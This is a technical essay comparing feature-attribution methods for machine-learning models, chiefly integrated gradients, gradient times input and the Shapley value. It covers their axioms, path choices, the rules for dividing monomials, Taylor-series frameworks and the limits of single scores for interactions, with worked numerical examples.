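**Non-decreasing positivity** rules out the path that doubles back, because that path gives x₂ a score of −1 although x₁·x₂ never falls between the baseline and the input. To prove the first row of the table, Lundstrom and colleagues shift and reflect the features so that the baseline is zero and the input is positive. They then add a steep enough linear function to the model to make it a valid cost function. For example, −x₁·x₂ falls as its features rise from 0 to 1, but −x₁·x₂ + x₁ + x₂ has the derivatives 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, which are never negative when the features are between 0 and 1. Friedman's theorem covers the new function.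 By linearity, they can then subtract the scores of x₁ + x₂, which completeness and dummy already determine.

This axiom is easy to accept for input features, because a negative score would be misleading if changing a feature from its baseline value to its input value can only raise the model's output. The axiom applies directly only to models whose output rises throughout the box between baseline and input, and few trained networks meet this condition. Combined with linearity, however, it limits the scores of every model.

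**Affine scale invariance** requires that scores not depend on the units of the features. If an engineer converts a model, its input and its baseline from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the temperature should keep its score. Any baseline and input that differ in every feature can be shifted and rescaled to (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), so a path method must use the same path for all such pairs, up to shifting and rescaling. Symmetry then requires that path to be the diagonal. If x₁ were greater than x₂ on some stretch of the path, the method would give them different scores for a symmetric function that changes only on that stretch.

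The requirement is reasonable wherever units are arbitrary, and harmless for pixels, which all share one unit. The second row of the table depends more on the assumption of a single path, because the Shapley value satisfies every other condition in that row. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the assumption on the grounds that one path takes less computation than many. That is a good reason to choose IG, but it does not make the Shapley value wrong. A mixture such as the average of IG and the Shapley value also has every property in the first two rows except the single path. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), this average gives (¾, ¼).

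Proportionality excludes the Shapley value. Suppose a credit model uses only an applicant's total income from two jobs and ignores anything above 3, so that F = min(x₁ + x₂, 3). For incomes of 1 and 3, IG gives (0.75, 2.25), which is proportional to the incomes. The Shapley value gives (0.5, 2.5), because the larger income can reach the cap on its own.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs or profits than for explaining a network, whose features are seldom amounts of the same thing. It is somewhat more persuasive when combined with affine scale invariance, which extends it from sums to weighted sums. Together, the two axioms require that for a single neuron, whose output depends on w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ plus a constant, each feature's score be proportional to wᵢxᵢ. Many people would accept this. Someone who prefers the Shapley value could still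 argue that a feature able to saturate the neuron by itself deserves more than a proportional share once the neuron saturates.

**Symmetric monotonicity** goes back to work by H. Peyton Young on the incentives of producers. An example uses F = x₁·x₂² and G = x₂³/3 at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The slope of F in x₁ and the slope of G in x₂ are both x₂². Each slope is therefore at most the other, so the axiom requires x₁'s score for F to equal x₂'s score for G. G depends only on x₂, so x₂'s score for G is the whole output, ⅓. x₁'s score for F is then also ⅓, which leaves ⅔ for x₂. IG gives these scores, while the Shapley value gives (½, ½).

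The axiom singles out IG because it compares the scores of different features. If it compared only the scores of the same feature in two models, every average of monotone path methods would satisfy it. In cost sharing, the stronger version amounts to charging equal prices for goods with equal marginal costs. A similar argument supports it for pixels, which share a unit. But in a model with income and age as features, it is hard to say why a slope per dollar should be comparable to a slope per year.

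These results also cover ReLU networks wherever IG is defined, under extra conditions. For averages of paths, the paths must not run along kinks. Symmetric monotonicity compares derivatives, so for ReLU networks Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or replace the derivatives with differences over short distances. They also characterise IG by its scores for monomials. They doubt that any method is best for every purpose, because in cost sharing no method has all the properties one might want.

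### Coordinates inside a network

Another argument for the straight line applies to the internal layers of a network. Let h be the activations of one layer and G(h) the output that the rest of the network computes from them. Researchers often describe activations by directions that combine several neurons, which they can choose in many ways. The score of one direction should not depend on which other directions they choose.

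The Shapley value fails this requirement. For G = h₁·h₂·h₃, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and activations (1, 1, 1), the Shapley value of h₃ is ⅓. If we instead describe the first two neurons by u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₂, the function becomes (u − v)·v·h₃, with activations u = 2 and v = 1. Setting v to 1 while u stays at 0 gives h₁ = −1 and h₂ = 1, a combination that the first calculation never used, and the Shapley value of h₃ drops to ⅙. IG gives h₃ a score of ⅓ in both descriptions, because the straight line passes through the same activations in both.

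Suppose that the path depends only on its two end points and that every invertible affine change of coordinates carries the old path to the new one. One such change fixes every point on the line through the end points and moves all other points ten times as far from it. The end points have not moved, so the path must not change. But if the path left the line, its furthest point would now be ten times as far away, so the path must stay on the line. Any doubling back along the line cancels, and the result is IG. An average of paths that leave the line fails for the same reason, because the stretching would change how far from the line they go.

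This requirement is stronger than affine scale invariance, which rescales one feature at a time and so keeps the Shapley value's paths along the axes. It suits hidden layers better than inputs, because inputs such as income and age are meaningful on their own, and few users need scores that stay the same when mixtures of the two replace them.

The argument also covers only linear changes of coordinates, and the step from one layer to the next is usually non-linear. Suppose a hidden layer turns an input x into h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the output is h₁·h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, the activations follow the curve (t, t²), which gives scores of (⅓, ⅔). A straight line between the same endpoints gives (½, ½), so anyone who wants a straight path has to choose the layer in which it is straight.

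Conductance, a 2018 method for scoring hidden neurons, uses the straight line between the inputs and the curve it produces in the hidden layer. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that this curve need not be monotone and take this as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful. For example, a neuron may switch on and then off as an image brightens. In the counterexample with scores (1, −1), the second coordinate could be such a neuron, and −1 would then be the correct score for the drop in output when it switched off. Non-decreasing positivity is therefore less convincing for hidden neurons than for inputs.

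### Gradient times input plus a remainder

The axioms also tie every method that satisfies them to gradient times input, though how closely is open to question. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that satisfy completeness for a fixed baseline, linearity and dummy, which they call sensitivity. For a model f with continuous second derivatives, they expand f around any point x₀ into a constant, a linear part and a remainder R. Dummy and completeness fix the scores of the first two parts, and linearity allows adding them up:

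A(f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + A(R)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With x₀ = x, the first term is gradient times input.

To bound the second term, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that all d features lie between 0 and 1 and that a small change in the model's values causes only a small change in its scores. Precisely, if two models never differ by more than ε, their scores may differ by at most L·ε in length. Let M be the largest size of the matrix of second derivatives. Then

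‖A(R)‖ ≤ ½·L·d·M

For a linear model, M is zero, and every method that meets the conditions gives the same scores as gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive because methods that satisfy them tend to produce similar attributions. They also conclude that known faults of gradient times input may carry over to all of these methods.

The theorem supports this conclusion only for nearly linear models. The identity allows gradient times input and IG to differ by any amount. In the running example, F = x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 3), gradient times input gives (20, 36) and IG gives (8, 12), so the scores of the remainder are (−12, −24), which are larger in magnitude than the IG scores.

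The assumption behind the bound also excludes IG. The function 0.001·sin(1,000,000·(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.001 in size, but with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) its IG scores are (1,000, −1,000). Increasing the frequency makes these scores grow without limit, so no constant L is large enough. The Shapley value meets the assumption, with L at most 2·√d, because it uses only the model's values. But for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the bound is about 58 million times M. Bounding the remainder for IG directly, from how fast the gradient changes along the line, gives ½·√d·M. This is much tighter, but it still gives little information about a strongly curved model.

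For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau sketch an extension that smooths the network slightly, applies the theorem and then gradually removes the smoothing. As the smoothing shrinks, the second derivatives at the kinks grow without limit, and so does the bound. Gradient times input can differ widely from IG even when a function is linear in each region, so a ReLU network's linearity in each region does not justify setting M to zero. Examples include the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and the ordinary ImageNet networks that Hesse and colleagues tested.

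Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose giving up completeness and dummy. They keep linearity and require that the scores converge whenever a sequence of models converges uniformly to f. By a classical theorem of analysis, each score is then a weighted integral of the model's values over the input space, and the user chooses the weights instead of a path. With two features, one natural choice scores x₁ by averaging f over all values of x₂ while holding x₁ at its input value, and scores x₂ likewise. For f = x₁, this gives x₂ a score of ½, whereas dummy would require zero because f does not use x₂.

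### Who chooses the path

The axioms constrain how to divide the credit along a given path more than they constrain which path to take. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, treat these as two separate problems. To divide the credit, they define feature i's trace as the product of its derivative and its speed at each moment along the path. They assume completeness, linearity, a score of zero for features whose trace is always zero, and a score for each feature that depends only on its own trace. They also assume that for any possible trace of feature i, some model has that trace for i and zero traces for all other features. In that model, feature i must receive the entire change in output, which is the integral of its trace. Every other model with the same trace for i must give it the same score, so only the path-method formula satisfies the assumptions.

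Much of this theorem's conclusion is already contained in its assumption about traces, but the theorem does narrow the question to which path to use. In 2020, Xu and colleagues used a path that gradually removes blur from an image. Guided integrated gradients, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a path that depends on the model. In its simplest form, it always moves the features with the smallest absolute derivatives first. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, its inventors blamed noisy heatmaps on noise that builds up along the straight line.

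Completeness still holds because the path ends at the input. Dummy and implementation invariance also hold, because the method uses only derivatives and the path is monotone. But linearity fails because the path depends on the model. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). For x₁·x₂ + x₁, the derivatives at the start are 1 and 0, so x₂ moves first and the scores are (2, 0). For x₁·x₂ + x₂, they are (0, 2). The terms x₁ and x₂ alone have scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) on any path. If linearity held, subtracting each term's scores from those of its sum would give the same scores for x₁·x₂ in both cases, but the results are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

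Guided IG also violates affine scale invariance. For x₁·x₂ + 2·x₁ + x₂, the guided path moves x₂ first and gives scores of (3, 1). If x₁ is measured in units a quarter of the size, its input value becomes 4 and its derivative shrinks to a quarter. The path then moves x₁ first and gives (2, 2). A user of guided IG therefore has to justify the choice of units as well as the method.

Zhang and colleagues prefer a path that does not depend on the model. They start from a simple reference distribution, such as random noise. Among the flows that turn this into the data distribution, they look for the one with the lowest average squared speed. The path for an input is the route along which this flow carries a reference point to the input. In the ideal case each route is a straight line, so the method is IG with a baseline that depends on the input. For example, with one feature, if the reference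 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the data are normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the ideal flow moves each point z to 5 + 2z. The input 9 then gets the baseline 2, and the input 1 gets −2.

Linearity holds because the path is the same for every model. Completeness also holds, but the totals for two inputs now refer to different baselines, which makes them harder to compare. Squared distance also depends on the features' units, so changing the units can change which baseline is assigned to an input. Nobody can compute the ideal flow for images, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a trained generative model whose paths may bend. An extra round of training meant to straighten the paths made the attributions more consistent between training runs. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their paths are better than others for every purpose.

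*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from known causal relations among the features. In its main application, a protein called a transcription factor regulates a gene, and a model makes predictions from the activity of both. If the model relies on the gene, IG credits the gene but not the transcription factor that regulates it. Causal IG uses a second model to predict each feature from its causes. It then splits the feature's change along the path into a part that the causes explain and a residual, and gives the credit for the explained part to the causes.

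Suppose F = x₂, and x₂ equals 3·x₁ plus a residual. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 5), x₁ accounts for 3 of the 5 in x₂ and the residual for 2. IG gives the attributions (0, 5), and causal IG gives (3, 2). Both satisfy completeness, but causal IG violates dummy, as Michiels and colleagues acknowledge, because it attributes 3 to x₁, which F does not use. Causal IG satisfies linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance only under conditions on the causal graph and the second model.

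The method of Michiels and colleagues evaluates the gradient at points on the same straight line as IG, although they describe it as routing the path along the causal graph. It differs from IG in which features it credits for each movement. In a synthetic test with known causal effects, it ranked features about as accurately as a causal version of the Shapley value and cut the computing time from hours to minutes. A biologist looking for the factor that drives a response may well prefer the attributions (3, 2), but someone auditing which inputs the model uses needs (0, 5), and therefore needs the dummy axiom.

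## How each method divides a product of features

When a model's output contains a product such as x₁·x₂², completeness, linearity and dummy fix the sum of the two features' scores but not each feature's share. Each method has its own rule for dividing the product between the features. For gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value, this rule can be written in one line, and it determines the method's scores for a much larger class of models.

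### Rules for a single monomial

Take a monomial M = x₁^m₁·…·xₙ^mₙ with a baseline of zero, and let d = m₁ + … + mₙ be its degree. Differentiating M with respect to feature i brings down the exponent mᵢ and removes one factor of xᵢ. Gradient times input then multiplies by xᵢ, which restores the factor:

Gradient times inputᵢ = mᵢ·M(x)

M is homogeneous of degree d, so its derivatives at t·x are tᵈ⁻¹ times those at x, and IG equals gradient times input divided by d, as shown earlier:

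IGᵢ = (mᵢ/d)·M(x)

The Shapley value switches the features from zero to their input values in a random order. M stays at zero until the last of its features switches, and that switch produces the whole of M. Each of the s features in M is equally likely to come last, so

Shapleyᵢ = M(x)/s

Under all three rules, features that do not appear in M score zero.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare IG and the Shapley value on x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), where the output is 2¹⁰¹. The table also includes gradient times input and the running example, F = x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 3).

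| Method | Scores for x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, as multiples of 2¹⁰¹ | Scores for the running example | Total for the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (100, 1) | (20, 36) | 56 |
| IG | (100/101, 1/101) | (8, 12) | 20 |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (11, 9) | 20 |

The Shapley value splits the 18 from the term x₁·x₂² evenly between the two features and gives x₁ the 2 from the term x₁, so the scores are (11, 9). Both methods' scores sum to the full output of 20, but IG ranks x₂ first and the Shapley value ranks x₁ first.

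Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the even split of x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ unsophisticated, given that we know how the function works. They consider IG's split more equitable because it credits each feature for the number of times it appears in the product.

If the 101 factors were separate features, the Shapley value would give each of them 1/101 of the output. The 100 factors that belong to x₁ would together get 100/101, which is x₁'s share under IG. IG therefore divides a monomial's output equally among its factors, while the Shapley value divides it equally among its features, so the two methods agree on any monomial whose features all have the same exponent. They also agree on every polynomial of degree 2 or less, and on every polynomial in which no exponent exceeds 1.

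### Other weights along the straight line

IG gives every point on the line from baseline to input the same weight. With a weight function w(t), the score becomes

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∫₀¹ w(t)·∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

For a monomial with a baseline of zero, the derivative again shrinks by tᵈ⁻¹, whichever feature it belongs to. This gives

Aᵢ = mᵢ·c(d)·M(x), where c(d) = ∫₀¹ w(t)·tᵈ⁻¹ dt

The weights affect only c(d), which depends on the degree and is the same for all features, so the scores of features i and j are always in the ratio mᵢ to mⱼ. No choice of weights along the straight line can therefore produce the Shapley value's even split of x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. For a sum of monomials, the weights affect the ratio because they change how much each degree contributes.

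Gradient times input puts all the weight at t = 1, which makes c(d) = 1. IG has w(t) = 1 and c(d) = 1/d. Completeness requires c(d) = 1/d for every degree d, because the exponents add up to d. IG is the only method in this family that satisfies completeness, since the integrals of w(t)·tᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2, … determine w.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) introduce a recent member of the family in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. Their method draws a new baseline at random from the line between the original baseline and the input, computes IG from there, and averages the scores over many draws. They prove that this equals a weighted average of the gradient, where the weight w(t) is the probability that the drawn baseline lies before t. The gradient at t counts only if the draw falls before t, because IG from a drawn baseline covers only the rest of the line. They call the general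 form, which allows any non-negative weight function, path-weighted IG.

If every point on the line is equally likely to be drawn, w(t) = t and c(d) = 1/(d + 1). For the running example, path-sampled IG gives (5.5, 9). These scores total 14.5 instead of 20 because they add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line, and that average is 5.5. Sensitivity(a) can also fail. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output of 3x² − 4x changes from 0 to −1, but the score of x is 3·⅔ − 4·½ = 0.

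Kamalov and colleagues propose the method to reduce the effect of noisy gradients. They model the gradient along the line as a smooth signal plus noise that is independent from point to point, and prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the scores to a third of IG's. When they added artificial noise to the gradients of three functions of three variables, the variance was 0.33 to 0.34 times IG's.

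However, the scores also shrink. For a linear function they are half the IG scores, and halving the IG scores would itself cut the variance to a quarter. The noise rises by about 15% relative to the size of the scores. The comparison with IG is more favourable at higher degrees. For a monomial of degree 2, the scores shrink by only a third, and the relative noise falls by about 13%.

Low weights near the baseline also bring back some of the saturation problem. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, uniform path sampling attributes 0.25 to the feature, although the output rises by 1. In the 2016 ImageNet experiment, most class scores levelled off within the first fifth of the line, where w(t) is at most 0.2.

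### From monomials to analytic functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved in 2023 that a method's scores for monomials measured from the baseline determine its scores for every analytic function on a box of inputs, provided that the method is defined for all these functions and meets two conditions. The method must be linear, and it must satisfy a form of continuity in which the scores for the Taylor polynomials of any analytic function F around the baseline converge to the scores for F as the degree grows.

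Tₖ is a finite weighted sum of monomials, with weights that depend only on the derivatives of F at the baseline. By linearity, the scores for Tₖ are the same weighted sum of the monomials' scores. Two methods that agree on all monomials therefore agree on every Tₖ. By continuity, the scores for F are the limits of the scores for Tₖ, so the two methods also agree on F.

Linearity and continuity are both necessary. Guided IG, whose path depends on the model, is not linear, so its scores for separate monomials do not determine its scores for their sum. Without continuity, a linear method could match IG on every polynomial but use a different rule for exp(x₁·x₂), which is not a finite sum of monomials.

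IG meets the continuity condition when the Taylor series converges, because the derivatives of Tₖ then converge uniformly to those of F, so their averages along the line converge too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that IG is the only linear and continuous method that gives feature i the fraction mᵢ/d of each monomial. John Harsanyi noticed in 1963 that the Shapley value divides every pure interaction equally among the features involved. Any function is a finite sum of pure interactions, so linearity is then enough to determine the scores, without a continuity condition or a Taylor series.

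The function x₁·sin x₂ shows how the shares combine. Its Taylor series around (0, 0) is

x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₂³/6 + x₁·x₂⁵/120 − …

At (1, π/2) the output is 1. IG gives x₁ half of the first term, a quarter of the second and a sixth of the third, which add up to 0.785 − 0.161 + 0.013 = 0.637. Later terms hardly change this, and x₂ gets the remaining 0.363. IG gives x₁ more credit, even though x₁ never has the larger exponent, because the negative second term subtracts three times as much from x₂ as from x₁. The Shapley value gives (½, ½), and gradient times input gives (1, 0), because sin x₂ is flat at π/2.

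The theorem also suggests a way to design new methods, which is to choose any shares for the features in each monomial. The resulting method satisfies completeness if the shares add up to 1, and dummy if absent features get a share of zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recommend looking for more rules of this kind. A practical rule needs a formula that avoids computing the Taylor coefficients one by one, because there are about 11 billion possible coefficients of degree 2 alone for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

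The continuity condition requires the Taylor series around the baseline to converge over the whole box, but the series of an analytic function is guaranteed to converge only near the baseline. The series of the sigmoid around zero, for example, converges only between −π and π. For F = sigmoid(x) with baseline 0 and input 4, the IG score is about 0.48, while the scores for the Taylor polynomials alternate between positive and negative values that grow larger as the degree increases, so IG itself fails the condition for this function.

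A different continuity condition avoids the gap. It requires a method's scores to converge whenever the models and their first derivatives converge uniformly over the box. Polynomials can approximate any function with continuous first derivatives in this sense, so if a linear method meets the condition, its scores for monomials determine its scores for all such functions, whether or not their Taylor series converge. Gradient times input, IG and the Shapley value are all linear and meet the condition. The result does not cover ReLU networks because their derivatives jump, although for most inputs their IG scores are limits of the scores of softplus networks.

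### Fourteen methods in terms of Taylor series

Deng, Zou and colleagues published two earlier and broader comparisons. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) rewrote fourteen attribution methods as rules for dividing Taylor terms. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) revised the framework and its criteria. Both papers distinguish independent effects, which are terms involving a single feature, from interaction effects, which involve several.

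The 2023 paper illustrates this with a model that recognises a study room from the objects in it:

F = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

Each feature is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its independent effect of 3 and a third of the interaction, or 3.67 in total, and gives the desk and the lamp 0.67 each. IG gives the same scores, because all the exponents are 1. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time and records the drop in output, gives 5 to the book and 2 to each of the others. These add up to 9, because occlusion counts the whole interaction three times.

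Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division:

- An independent effect goes entirely to its own feature.
- An interaction effect goes only to the features involved in it.
- Those features together receive all of it.

They find that the Shapley value, IG and the standard version of DeepLIFT, called Rescale, satisfy all three principles. Occluding single features breaks the third. Occluding image patches can also break the second, because it gives every pixel in a patch the same score, including credit for interactions that do not involve that pixel. Two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation also break the second, because they credit features that increase a neuron's input with effects that come only from features that decrease it.

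According to the 2021 paper, DeepLIFT Rescale applies IG's rule to one layer at a time. Each input feature's share therefore depends on how the network splits its calculation into layers, which fits with DeepLIFT's failure to satisfy implementation invariance.

For a linear method, the three principles add little to the axioms. If a term involves only one feature, the other features get zero from it by dummy, so that feature gets the full amount by completeness. Dummy and completeness imply the second and third principles in the same way. Every average of path methods therefore meets all three, including the method that always moves x₁ first and gives (2, 18) for the running example. The principles are good reasons to reject occlusion scores as a division of the output, but they don't determine whether IG or the Shapley value divides a product correctly.

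How gradient times input fits into the two frameworks depends on the point around which the Taylor series is expanded. The 2021 paper expands the model around the input, where gradient times input uses only the first-order terms. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), moving back to a baseline of zero changes the output by −6 − 6 + 6. Gradient times input gives 6 to each feature and leaves out the last term, which is the interaction. The 2023 paper expands around the baseline but mistakenly still describes gradient times input as a first-order term. The gradient of x₁·x₂ at (0, 0) is zero, so the first-order terms of that expansion are zero. The rule for expansion around the baseline is mᵢ·M(x), which also gives (6, 6). IG and the Shapley value use the same shares in both expansions, because exchanging baseline and input only reverses the signs of their scores.

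Deng and colleagues had used different principles in 2021: a small error in the Taylor approximation, a correct division of its terms, and an unbiased baseline, from which all features lie at similar distances. IG with a fixed baseline fails the third because a black baseline biases attributions towards bright pixels. They say the Shapley value meets it, but when the baseline is black, a black pixel also has a Shapley value of zero, because switching it changes nothing. Judging the two methods differently therefore seems unjustified. In their tests on handwritten digits and ImageNet, methods that met more of these principles tended to perform better, but this correlation across fourteen methods does not isolate the effect of how each method divides a product.

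Both papers suggest using softplus to apply their results to ReLU networks, but softplus has the same convergence problem. The Taylor series of softplus with parameter α around a point z₀ converges only within a distance of √(z₀² + π²/α²) from z₀. As α grows and softplus approaches ReLU, this distance shrinks to |z₀|, the distance to the kink. The Taylor terms at the baseline then describe the network only as far as the nearest kink, and a deep network may have many more kinks between there and the input.

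### Does a larger exponent deserve more credit?

An exponent depends partly on how someone has chosen to describe a feature. Consider a model that computes the volume of a cylinder from its radius r and height h:

V = π·r²·h

For the volume of a cylinder, V = π·r²·h, IG with a baseline of zero attributes two thirds of the volume to the radius and one third to the height. If the model takes the base area, a = π·r², as its input instead of the radius, then V = a·h and IG attributes half to each input, even though the volume is the same. The Shapley value attributes half to each input in both cases.

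For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, replacing the input x₁ with u = x₁¹⁰⁰ turns the function into u·x₂ and changes IG's split from 100:1 to 1:1. A straight line in u and x₂ is a sharply curved path in x₁ and x₂. When x₂ has covered 1% of its distance along this path, x₁ has already covered about 95%, so x₂ makes nearly all of its rise while x₁ is high. The Shapley value stays the same because it uses only the function's outputs with each feature at its baseline or input value, and expressing x₁ as u does not change those outputs.

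This problem arises when a feature is transformed non-linearly, such as when an income is replaced by its logarithm or a radius by an area. Ordinary changes of unit do not cause it. Converting a radius from metres to centimetres multiplies every monomial by a constant and leaves the shares unchanged, as affine scale invariance requires.

When features can only be 0 or 1, IG can give different attributions for functions that agree on every possible input. For example, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ and x₁·x₂ are equal on these inputs, because 0¹⁰⁰ = 0 and 1¹⁰⁰ = 1, but at (1, 1) IG gives (100/101, 1/101) for the first and (½, ½) for the second. The functions differ only at values such as 0.5, which no real example has, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. IG's split of an interaction between such features therefore depends on how the network happens to behave at those values.

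All of this favours the Shapley value, but its division between the base and the height can change when two columns of data describe the base instead of one, just as IG's can change when the scale of a column changes. Suppose the model handles elliptical cylinders, whose base has two half-widths p and q, so that V = π·p·q·h. A round cylinder is the case where p and q both equal r. The Shapley value gives one third to each of p, q and h, so the base gets two thirds of the volume, where it got half when a single radius described it. IG gives the base two thirds both times, because splitting one feature into two does not change the number of factors.

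Economists have used the merging and splitting of customers as a reason to prefer one cost-sharing method to another. One of the characterisations of Aumann–Shapley prices that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list, by Yves Sprumont in 2005, rests on this idea. For a neural network, the question is which description of the inputs is more natural. In a table of medical measurements, the number of columns may be as arbitrary as their scales.

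### What changes with the baseline

The monomials themselves depend on the baseline. The product x₁·x₂, a pure interaction around (0, 0), becomes a sum of four terms around (1, 1):

x₁·x₂ = 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)·(x₂ − 1)

At the input (3, 2), the last three terms equal 2, 1 and 2, so each feature alone accounts for part of the total change of 5, and only 2 comes from their interaction. IG and the Shapley value both give (3, 2), compared with (3, 3) for the baseline (0, 0). Gradient times input gives (4, 3), compared with (6, 6) for that baseline.

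The Shapley value can be more sensitive to the baseline than IG. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises x₁'s Shapley share of the output change from 50% to about 75%, while IG's split stays at exactly 100:1. From the new baseline, changing x₁ alone raises the output by 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, changing x₂ alone raises it by 1, and the interaction adds another 2¹⁰⁰ − 1. The Shapley value gives x₁ its own effect and half the interaction. IG's split stays the same because both paths lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the derivative with respect to x₁ is always 100 times the derivative with respect to x₂.

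A statement such as "these two features only matter together" is therefore incomplete without a baseline. Comparing the scores of two models or two inputs requires using the same baseline for both, because a change of baseline can change the scores by itself.

### Choosing a split for a purpose

In their 2021 comparison of IG and the Shapley value, Deng and colleagues argue that both divisions are reasonable and that the choice depends on the case. Their example is

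F = x₁·x₂² + x₁³·x₂ + x₁²·x₂·x₃²

at the input (10, 2, 1), where the output is 2,240. IG gives about (1,593, 567, 80) and the Shapley value gives about (1,087, 1,087, 67). If the features are sums that three partners have invested and F is their profit, Deng and colleagues prefer IG, because a partner who pays more deserves a higher return. If the features are neighbouring pixels, they prefer the Shapley value, because a brighter pixel does not necessarily contribute more to recognising an object.

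The investment argument fits IG when the profit depends only on the total investment. If F = (x₁ + x₂)³, the profit at (10, 2) is 1,728, and IG gives the partners 1,440 and 288, in exact proportion to their investments. The Shapley value gives them 1,360 and 368. The argument does not fit the way IG divides a monomial, because those shares depend on the exponents and not on the amounts invested. For x₁·x₂ at (10, 2), IG gives each partner 10, although the first has invested five times as much as the second.

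The advice about pixels is difficult to follow because computing exact Shapley values for an image takes far too long, a limitation Deng and colleagues acknowledge. For inputs with many features, the methods they recommend include expected gradients, which averages IG over several baselines and so divides each product among its features according to their exponents.

Choosing an attribution method according to its purpose has a precedent in cost sharing. *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (1999), by Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin, compares the Shapley value, Aumann–Shapley prices and serial cost sharing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite this paper for the result that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

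Demand monotonicity requires that a customer who demands more never pays less in total, provided that extra demand never lowers the cost. IG violates the equivalent requirement for features. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), raising x₁ from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. The IG score of x₁ nevertheless falls from 1 to 0, because x₂ is now the smaller feature everywhere on the line past the baseline. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from ½ to 1. If a lender's model never penalises income, the lender would have trouble defending an explanation that gives applicants a lower score for income because their income is higher. For that use, demand monotonicity may matter more than proportional shares.

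Dividing the output among the features is the wrong goal for some questions. For example, an engineer may want to know how sensitive x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ is to small errors in each measurement. Gradient times input, divided by the output, gives 100 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. These are the approximate percentage changes in the output when each feature alone rises by 1%. The actual changes are about 170% and 1%.

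## What one score per feature cannot say about interactions

An attribution method returns one number per feature, however it divides a product between features. That number combines the feature's own effect with its share of any interactions, and *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) points out that a reader can't tell which of the two made a score large. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) makes the same criticism of Shapley values and of LIME, a method that explains a prediction with a simple model fitted around the input.

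Two small functions, worked here from the formulas, show how much this can hide:

F = x₁·x₂ and G = ½·(x₁² + x₂²)

With baseline (0, 0), F is a pure interaction. G has no interaction, because it is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Their gradients are (x₂, x₁) and (x₁, x₂), which are equal wherever x₁ = x₂. This holds at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input (1, 1), so saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) each give F and G the same scores at that input.

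| | F = x₁·x₂ | G = ½·(x₁² + x₂²) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at (t, t) | (t, t) | (t, t) |
| Gradient times input at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| IG at (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley value at (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Output after resetting x₂ to 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Mixed second derivative | 1 | 0 |
| IG at (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, ½) |

Resetting x₂ removes the whole output of F but only half the output of G, and the scores at (1, 1) don't show this difference. The mixed second derivative, ∂²/∂x₁∂x₂, distinguishes the functions because it measures how the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ changes. IG scores at (2, 1) also distinguish them, because the line to that input leaves the diagonal.

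The scores don't even limit the size of the interaction. The function (x₁ − x₂)² has zero value and zero gradient everywhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so adding c·(x₁ − x₂)² to F (c = ½ gives G) leaves every score in the table for (1, 1) unchanged. The pair formula then gives an interaction of 1 − 2c, which can be any real number.

ReLU networks have the same problem. On the diagonal, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½) both have a gradient of (0, 0) up to the midpoint and (1, 1) after it, so their IG scores at (1, 1) are both (½, ½), even though the first function has an interaction of 1 and the second has none. The mixed second derivative doesn't distinguish them here, because it is zero for both wherever it exists.

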